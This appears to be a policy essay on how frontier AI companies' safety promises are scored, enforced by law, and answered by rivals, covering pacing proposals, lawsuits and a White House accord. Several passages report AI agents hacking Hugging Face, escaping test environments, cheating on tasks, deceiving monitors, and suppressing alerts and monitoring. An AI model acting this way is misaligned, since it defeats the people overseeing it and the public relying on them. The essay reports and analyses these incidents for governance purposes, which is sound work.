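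Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework in July 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Chinese companies such as Z.ai work under binding national rules, which may explain why they make few voluntary promises but not why Z.ai hasn't kept this one. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the institute's approach to the index penalises open models. Customers who download Mistral's models decide how to deploy them and which controls to add, so the complaint is fair for some indicators. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised, since Nvidia also releases open models and has published one.

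### Faults of scoring

Vague promises are easier to keep. In the White House study, twelve of the sixteen companies got the point for "advancing" AI safety research, which a single research project or software tool could earn. By contrast, only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Companies have a security reason to keep quiet about such programmes, so vagueness doesn't explain the whole difference. But a scorer who gives both promises the same weight rewards companies for choosing loose language. Meta's framework of February 2025 promised protection against theft only as far as was "commercially practicable", and it's hard to imagine what evidence would prove a breach. One remedy is to grade the wording of each promise before looking at conduct and publish the two results separately.

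Companies that make more promises have more chances to break one. A company that makes twenty promises and keeps sixteen scores 80%, while one that makes two easy promises and keeps both scores 100%. If the public looks only at the percentages, the first company will learn to promise less. The scorer should publish the number of promises as well as the rate, and perhaps compare companies only on promises they all made. The Seoul commitments are useful for this comparison because every signatory made the same promises.

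Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its expert graders share its concerns. Those views affect the choice of indicators as well as the grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company could reject the call and ignore the survey without breaking any promise. The index still has value, since people who worry about a danger often know most about it, and the institute shows readers the evidence it gave the panel. But a second panel with different views, grading the same evidence, would show how much the results depend on the graders.

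A good average can also hide one serious breach. Each indicator in the White House study is worth about 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI lost as much for not documenting an insider-threat programme as for not helping citizens to understand AI, although a stolen model could do far more damage than a missing education campaign. In the worked example, the score would be 80% whether the one broken promise was to publish a blog post or to hold back a dangerous model. Giving serious promises more weight helps a little, but then the result depends on the weights. It's safer to leave the few most serious promises out of the average and list them separately, with a mark and the evidence for each.

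Scores may also change what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that more than half of them now answer it, when almost none were interested at first. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, but the rise in responses is real. However, companies might improve only their documents. A company could raise its score in the White House study by clearly describing security measures it already has, without making its model weights any safer.

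## When the law holds a project to its statements

A low score may embarrass a company, but a court can fine it or order it to change what it does. Most of the laws that cover AI companies' statements punish falsehoods, however, and a broken promise isn't always a falsehood. Anthropic states on its web page *Voluntary Commitments* that employees have an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. If there were no such channel, the statement would be false on the day Anthropic published it. A promise such as "We will pause if our safeguards are late" is harder to call false, because fraud law generally treats a promise as a lie only if the company didn't intend to keep it when it made it. Some newer laws on frontier AI also penalise a company for not following its own published plan.

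### Laws that require a safety framework

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They may change the framework, even to withdraw a promise, as long as they publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days of making it.

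The law also bans developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the ban covers large developers' claims about following their own frameworks. Statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances" are exempt, but they must meet both conditions. Suppose a company announces that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and this turns out to be wrong. The exemption would probably protect the company if it had tested the model thoroughly, but probably not if it had sincerely relied on an afternoon of casual testing.

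Legislators added this exception while the bill was under discussion and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The $1 million limit applies to each violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A $1 million fine would hardly deter the company, but a public finding that it had lied about catastrophic risk might.

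New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes in a comparison of earlier drafts.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the serious risks those models create. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it and send it to the European Commission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that breaks the code does not automatically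 breach the Act, because it may show that it complies another way. But the Commission can fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The European Commission |
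| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalties known by early December 2026 | None | None possible yet | None |

A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe the Commission $1.5 billion, as much as the maximum for 1,500 violations in California. However, Californians can read the whole framework, apart from redactions that the company must justify. The European code mostly requires companies to report to the regulator, so the public may never see the statements that the larger penalty enforces.

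The absence of penalties is weak evidence that companies comply, because the laws are new and investigations take time. In the one well-known accusation under SB 53, over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued in its defence that its own framework was ambiguous.

### Consumer deception law

Older consumer laws apply to AI companies too. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Only the commission can sue under this federal rule. For a first offence it can usually obtain only an order, and the company can be fined if it later disobeys. Facebook agreed to such an order after the commission accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order.

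A promise about catastrophic risk fits this test less well than a promise about privacy. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care whether its maker would pause training in two years. The commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which would be easier if the company had advertised it.

States have their own versions. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, which seeks up to $10,000 per violation. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the suit includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation against the company, along with claims about ChatGPT's dangers to children. The state wants Altman held personally liable. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General alleges the defendants'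 public statements "upon personal knowledge" and everything else only "upon information and belief". Anyone can read the statements, but a state usually needs a court's help to find out what a company did.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after an investigation. He had subpoenaed the company in September, two months after its models broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law.

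The suit concerns both OpenAI's statements and its safeguards. Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He alleges that "in truth" it developed dangerous models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

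The difference between 80 and 27 is the easiest part of the case to check, though it doesn't prove deception. The case depends largely on what OpenAI had told the public it would disclose, and on whether the missing incidents were as serious as the published ones. The state has a strong argument if OpenAI presented the 27 as a full list, but if OpenAI presented them as examples, the state would have to show that leaving out the others misled people. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the other incidents.

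Bonta can also win without proving that OpenAI said anything false, because a public nuisance claim doesn't require a statement. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. A judge could order better safeguards on the nuisance claim without deciding whether OpenAI kept its word.

The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. The total would be at most $265,000 if the court counted only 53 undisclosed incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. California courts have accepted high violation counts. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up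 any profits it made from the alleged violations, which may exceed the fines.

### What Anthropic told investors

Since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the company has had to answer to investors for its statements as well. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the newly issued shares can sue if the registration statement (the document that describes the company to buyers) contained a false statement of material fact or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. A separate rule, Rule 10b-5, covers later statements that could influence investors, including speeches and essays, but requires proof of intent or recklessness. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also enforce this rule. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the commission's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after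 two crashes.

Anthropic's warnings to investors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the equivalent part of Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The table compares some of what Anthropic told investors with what it has told the public.

| Subject | To investors | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | With the right choices, Amodei writes, the risks can be made "very small" |
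| Cost of safety | Safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth | It has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" |
| Checking its own models | Its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline" as they get better at concealing their aims | A severe hidden fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely |
| AI that improves AI | In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this | Amodei wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement |

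None of these pairs is a flat contradiction. The public has arguably heard the starker account of the danger, since *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic can also consistently pursue self-improving AI while asking for a law to limit it, because a law would slow its rivals too. But someone who had heard only Amodei's call for speed limits might not realise that, according to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that this kind of AI was the core of its business plan.

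Anthropic gave investors one useful example of how safety work can slow it down. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. Investors can tell from this that the company will accept a delay of that length, but not how much more it would accept.

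The threat of liability seems to have made Anthropic more candid. In its original filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a large acceleration in its research until afterwards. One week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it disclosed that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, and deleted a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it, as Zinner found by comparing the versions. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible when it has already occurred, which may be why Anthropic rewrote the warning. Congress protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in a company's first share offering.

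However, securities law protects people who buy shares, and they can recover money only if they lose some. If Anthropic broke a safety promise and its profits rose, its shareholders would have nothing to claim. People harmed by the broken promise couldn't use this law unless they had also bought shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote at length about dangers to investors and little about dangers to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. This second prospectus would need a separate law, because no investor could sue over a document that had nothing to do with the shares.

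### OpenAI's founding mission

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, with the stated aim of making AI that benefits all of humanity. A charity must use its assets for its declared purpose, and state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing this. They can ask a court to block a sale, recover assets or remove directors, but there is no standard fine.

In September 2025, while OpenAI was seeking to restructure its business, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to the company about the deaths of people who had used chatbots. They told OpenAI that safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to Value the Markets' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

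The attorneys general allowed the restructuring the following month, on written conditions. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the company from releasing a model. The attorneys general were able to turn a broad mission into duties they could check because OpenAI needed their consent. They would have had much less influence over a company that had never been a charity.

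Elon Musk, a private donor, had less success. He helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million, and sued in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable purpose for profit. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The trial made many internal messages public, but the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. A deadline for suing is a particular problem for promises about the distant future, because a company may depart from them gradually and outsiders may not know when the breach began.

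Anthropic's mission depends on corporate law because the company was never a charity. As a public benefit corporation, it has a duty to weigh its stated purpose, which the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares. A few wealthy critics could afford that, but the law also protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

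### Promising less to avoid a lawsuit

Each of these laws gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises more vaguely. Commenters debated this under *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. One argued that companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and another replied that "you can always be more incentivized". The first commenter thought the penalty for false statements did more good than harm, provided the law also forced companies to be detailed enough. That condition matters because SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain subjects, such as cybersecurity and internal governance, but lets the company decide how demanding the framework should be.

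California's case against OpenAI adds to the worry. Bonta quotes the company's disclosure in early October that agents working inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites a report OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Outsiders want companies to publish this kind of information. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less, or not to study such problems at all.

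Anthropic's documents are the clearest sign that companies have adapted. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which could go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. The duty to follow one's own framework presumably applies to the compliance document, so California would find it harder to call a missed goal in the voluntary policy a violation. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both.

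A company may have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. It may want to set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one, and people who want ambitious goals should welcome that. But readers then need to know which promises are in which document. Anthropic could publish a single list of its commitments and mark the ones it accepts as legally enforceable.

Competition explains Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause better than SB 53 does. The decision came less than eight weeks after the law took effect, but Anthropic's staff were already discussing the rewrite in January 2025, months before the bill took its final form. Competition also better explains the clause about careless rivals that OpenAI added in April 2025. OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level after SB 53 came into force, and acted on it in August 2026. So there is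 good evidence that the law has changed where companies put their promises, but much less evidence that it has made them promise less.

Regulators could reduce the danger by being more lenient with companies that disclose their own breaches. For example, a company that reported a breach within 30 days could pay a smaller fine than one that waited for investigators to find it. Legislators could also require frameworks to include certain details, such as a named decision-maker and a numerical threshold where one exists, so that companies could no longer protect themselves by being vague.

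### A voluntary framework with secret terms

Six companies signed a public accord at the White House in September 2026. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it commits them to four layers of controls and audits, and leaves open the possibility of making these law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Nobody can sue a company merely for breaking the accord, but anyone can compare the company's conduct with the text. Deception law could apply if a signatory falsely told customers that it had completed the audits.

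Outsiders can't do the same with the government's separate arrangement for testing models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without the terms, outsiders don't know which models a company has agreed to submit, what it must do if officials find a danger, or whether it can withdraw without telling anyone. If a company says it has honoured the framework, they can't check whether it has done anything demanding.

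The government could publish the terms, the participants' names and the date each company submitted a model, while withholding any findings that might help an attacker.

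## How rivals and governments respond to a public plan

Rivals and governments also read a company's public plan and decide how to respond. If the plan is to slow down, a rival can slow down too, carry on as before, or use the chance to get ahead.

### When a statement can change a rival's choice

Imagine two companies that each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows what one of them gets, depending on what the other does.

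| Its own choice | If the other slows | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, when a lead is worth little | 3 | 2 |
| Race, when a lead is worth a lot | 5 | 2 |

When a lead is worth little, a company's best choice depends on p, the chance that the other company slows. Slowing brings 4p on average and racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better when p is above two-thirds. A company that puts the chance at 40% will race, because it expects 2.4 from racing and only 1.6 from slowing. If the other company's announcement raises that estimate to 80%, it will slow down, because it now expects 3.2 from slowing and 2.8 from racing.

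When a lead is very valuable, racing gives a company 2 + 3p, where p is the chance that its rival slows down. That is always more than the 4p it gets from slowing down. Even a company certain that its rival will slow does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and words alone don't change which choice is better. They call the first case a trust dilemma, because both companies would willingly slow down if each could count on the other to do the same.

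Trust is hard to create even there. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player in such a game may want the other player to cooperate whatever he plans to do himself. In the table, a company that means to race is still better off if its rival slows (3 instead of 2), so it too would announce that it was slowing. To be believed, a company therefore also needs to do something a racer wouldn't, such as accepting a loss in advance or letting outsiders check. Trust is also harder with more rivals. If a company has three, needs all of them to slow, and thinks each will decide independently, it has to be about 87% sure of each one.

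Checking can help even when a lead is worth a lot. Suppose the companies collect these payoffs every month for a year, and both race once one catches the other cheating. A company that cheats for six months before its rival notices gets 6 × 5 + 6 × 2 = 42, compared with 48 if it had slowed all year. Cheating from the start beats slowing only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. This calculation leaves out the danger that a few months' lead might be enough to win for good, and the danger that a fixed end date would tempt both companies to start racing shortly before it.

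### Which case describes AI

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each one matches a number in the example.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is confident that others will cooperate | p goes up |
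| Shared upside | Everyone gains more if all cooperate | 4 becomes 5 |
| Low exposure | A company that cooperates alone loses less | 0 becomes 1 |
| Low advantage | A company gains less by exploiting others' cooperation | 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates | 2 becomes 1 |

Any one of the last four changes lowers the confidence a company needs, from two-thirds to one-half. So besides trying to sound sincere, a company that wants rivals to follow it can propose a pause of a few weeks instead of an open-ended one, which limits what a rival risks by joining. It can also publish evidence of its own accidents, which may persuade rivals that racing is worse for everyone than they thought.

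Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that governments racing for superintelligence face a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers. The race could also produce a system nobody controls, and even winning could undermine democracy at home. They conclude that winning is worth less than mutual restraint. Their argument depends on governments sharing this view of the danger, because a government that expects to control whatever it builds will value a lead much more.

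Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thinks AI companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma but in a worse situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a pause as a chance to gain ground. Such a company might get a payoff of 3 if everyone races and only 2 if everyone slows down, so it would have no reason to join a slowdown even if it could verify that every rival had. Only a law, or evidence that changed its mind about the danger, would make it slow down.

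Each of the three descriptions may fit some companies or governments. A company that already worries about losing control of its models might slow down if it trusted its rivals, while a competitor more eager to win or a sceptical government would not. A public plan can therefore persuade some of its readers and still fail because the others don't slow down.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

Between June and November 2026, AI companies and their staff repeatedly appealed in public for a joint slowdown, which they came to call "pacing the frontier".

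| Date | What the speakers committed to | What they asked of others | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June, Anthropic's proposal | Research on how to verify a slowdown, and talks with published results | Leading developers in several countries to agree on common terms for stopping | No known slowdown that rivals could verify |
| July, staff letter | Nothing | The US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and each disclosed a temporary training pause |
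| 12 September, Amodei's first essay | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Rivals and governments to agree limits on the pace of AI | Evaluators had started work, and the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| 29 September, White House Accord | Four layers of controls, and regular meetings | No one outside the signatories | OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside evaluators |
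| 30 November, Amodei's second essay | Voluntary first steps, including a delay to Anthropic's next model | Congress to pass a law with five parts | Too early to tell |

Most of the commitments that have visibly been kept are ones a company could carry out alone. Proposals to slow down together have so far drawn statements of support, but the companies that actually paused decided to do so separately.

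### Anthropic's June proposal

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, warned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to be able to slow or pause AI development while research and institutions caught up. Quartz reported that Clark told CNN the industry was like a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

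The statement about Anthropic's own conduct was a cautious forecast with two conditions. If developers had a way to verify that others around the world had slowed, and if others at or near the frontier also slowed or paused, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". A rival would also have wanted to know who counts as near the frontier and how large a slowdown would be enough. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they left all three open. The firmer promise was to hold conversations with policymakers, researchers and other companies "in the coming months" and publish the results.

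Anthropic ruled out stopping alone as a solution because it would change which company was in front without starting the wider deliberation Anthropic wanted. It also acknowledged the temptation to cheat, since developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on while others paused might take the lead. A lead is very valuable in that case, so Anthropic had good reason to make verification a condition.

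In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Gordon Goldstein doubted that the world could build that verification in time. Writing for himself and not the council, he thought Anthropic was right to issue the warning but had understated the obstacles. Earlier arms control regimes took decades to develop, as Anthropic admitted. Inspectors would have to cover every serious developer in the world and monitor the supply of chips. Most importantly, China would have to take part, and Anthropic's text never mentions China by name. Goldstein thinks Beijing's interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce America's lead.

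His point about chips also offers some hope. A few firms design most AI chips, and he says TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacture, so governments that wanted to monitor large training runs could start with these companies. They would still have trouble tracking the chips after delivery, and more trouble seeing what the owners did with them.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) interprets the proposal largely as positioning. It notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days before the proposal, and that figures showing how fast AI is speeding up its research also advertise the company to investors. Anthropic released two new models five days after calling for a slowdown and, in the paper's view, had offered only a vague willingness to join one. The paper also quotes the industry analyst Holger Mueller,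 who wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or slow its competitors until it caught up.

The releases don't contradict the proposal, since nobody else had agreed to stop. The Fudan paper also treats it as significant that Dario Amodei did not sign a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He gave a reason this September, writing that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. This is plausible, although he said it only after Anthropic had become one of the leaders.

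Scientific American described sceptics who suspected that Anthropic's plan was a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company kept racing towards it. Their suspicion reflects a general objection to conditional promises, which is that a company gives up nothing if the condition can't be met. If slowing down would cost a company 10 units and it sees a 2% chance that its rivals will ever verifiably join, its promise has an expected cost of 0.2 units. The good publicity is probably worth more. A company can answer this objection only by working to make the condition achievable, with a budget, a date and results that others can inspect. Anthropic made a start by promising research and published talks, but it named no sum or deadline.

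### The staff letter

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included Amodei and senior scientists from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, made no promises on behalf of their companies.

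John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the chief scientists of two companies would both like to slow down, but each thinks the other is keen to race, both will race. Telling each of them privately about the other's view only partly solves this, because each may still wonder whether the other has been told too. A public list with both their names on it removes that doubt.

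The case for non-binding public statements is strongest in a trust dilemma, which common knowledge can solve. Common knowledge does less in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone may know that everyone wants a slowdown and still race. A chief scientist's signature also shows only what that scientist wants, and the company may decide otherwise. Schulman hoped that the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

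*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours. By early September both had disclosed temporary training pauses, of about two weeks at OpenAI and several weeks at Anthropic. Some people in the industry thought the letter had directly caused the pauses. Roon, an influential commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked on X whether this was a "success story".

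The letter may have made the pauses easier to announce, but both companies had more pressing reasons to pause. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a British government test. OpenAI also had its own rule about halting development at the Critical level. Rivals can't plan around a pause that they learn about afterwards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

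### Amodei's first essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had changed his mind about speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, because he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted companies to take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He said explicitly that this did not mean halting training.

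His plan had three steps, and he separated his own commitments from his requests more clearly than Anthropic had in June. First, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators regardless of what anyone else did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He said this agreement would need government support for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because they make the other steps verifiable. An evaluator at each company could tell rivals whether the company had slowed down, without revealing how it trains its models.

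Rivals replied the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said "the details need working through".

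None of those three replies specified how much a company would slow down, or when. Altman's delay of the listing came closest to a costly signal, but OpenAI could still raise money, and Basu notes that by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The replies did show that the leaders were willing to agree publicly, and that anyone who later opposed every limit would have to explain the change of mind.

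Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, responded to the agreement by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, or else show that they had only been trying to capture their regulators. A company could reply that it has argued against slowing alone. But that reply is weaker when the two leaders address each other, because Sacks was in effect asking them to go first together.

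Amodei had already written that even in a joint slowdown, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. If that lead is six months, the plan delays development by less than six months unless China joins. The plan also depends on an estimate of the lead, which is difficult to check and easy to adjust. A company that wanted to speed up again could announce that the lead had shrunk.

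In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, objected to who was making the plan. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell its shares. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, which is a fair question about any plan in which competitors limit how fast each other can move.

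### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that these competitors made an illegal deal when Amodei proposed a slowdown and the others publicly agreed on the same day. The subscribers argue that slower progress would give paying customers less for their money. They hope to represent paid subscribers across the country.

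American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. But they must show an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a complaint can't rest only on competitors behaving alike. The companies can argue that nobody agreed on anything definite, since Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help and Hassabis said the details were still open. The subscribers would also have to prove a loss.

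Good intentions would be a poor defence if there was an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule under which professional engineers refused to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that they couldn't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable. The argument that racing makes AI dangerous is uncomfortably similar, although an agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than an agreement to release them later.

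The suit shows that the names, definitions and dates that make a conditional plan useful to rivals also make a public statement look most like an invitation to collude. The September replies were vague, which helped the companies' lawyers but gave the other companies little to rely on.

Companies have lawful ways to reduce the conflict. The law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. A company can also decide on its own to slow down and publish that decision. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

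In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, so they did not fully side with either man. Regulators could use guidance to explain that sharing test methods is fairly safe but agreeing on release dates is not. Guidance is less risky than an exemption that companies might stretch to cover prices or customers. But companies would learn from guidance only what officials intend to prosecute. Private subscribers could still sue, so a company that wants full protection for a joint slowdown probably needs a law.

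### The White House Accord

On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. Three days later, the government brought together the leaders of six AI companies, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.

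Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
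4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Every signatory now accepts outside assessment in some form, so Amodei's first step has wide support. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which was the purpose of his second step. The findings go to the company's own board, so these controls would not tell a rival whether another signatory had slowed down.

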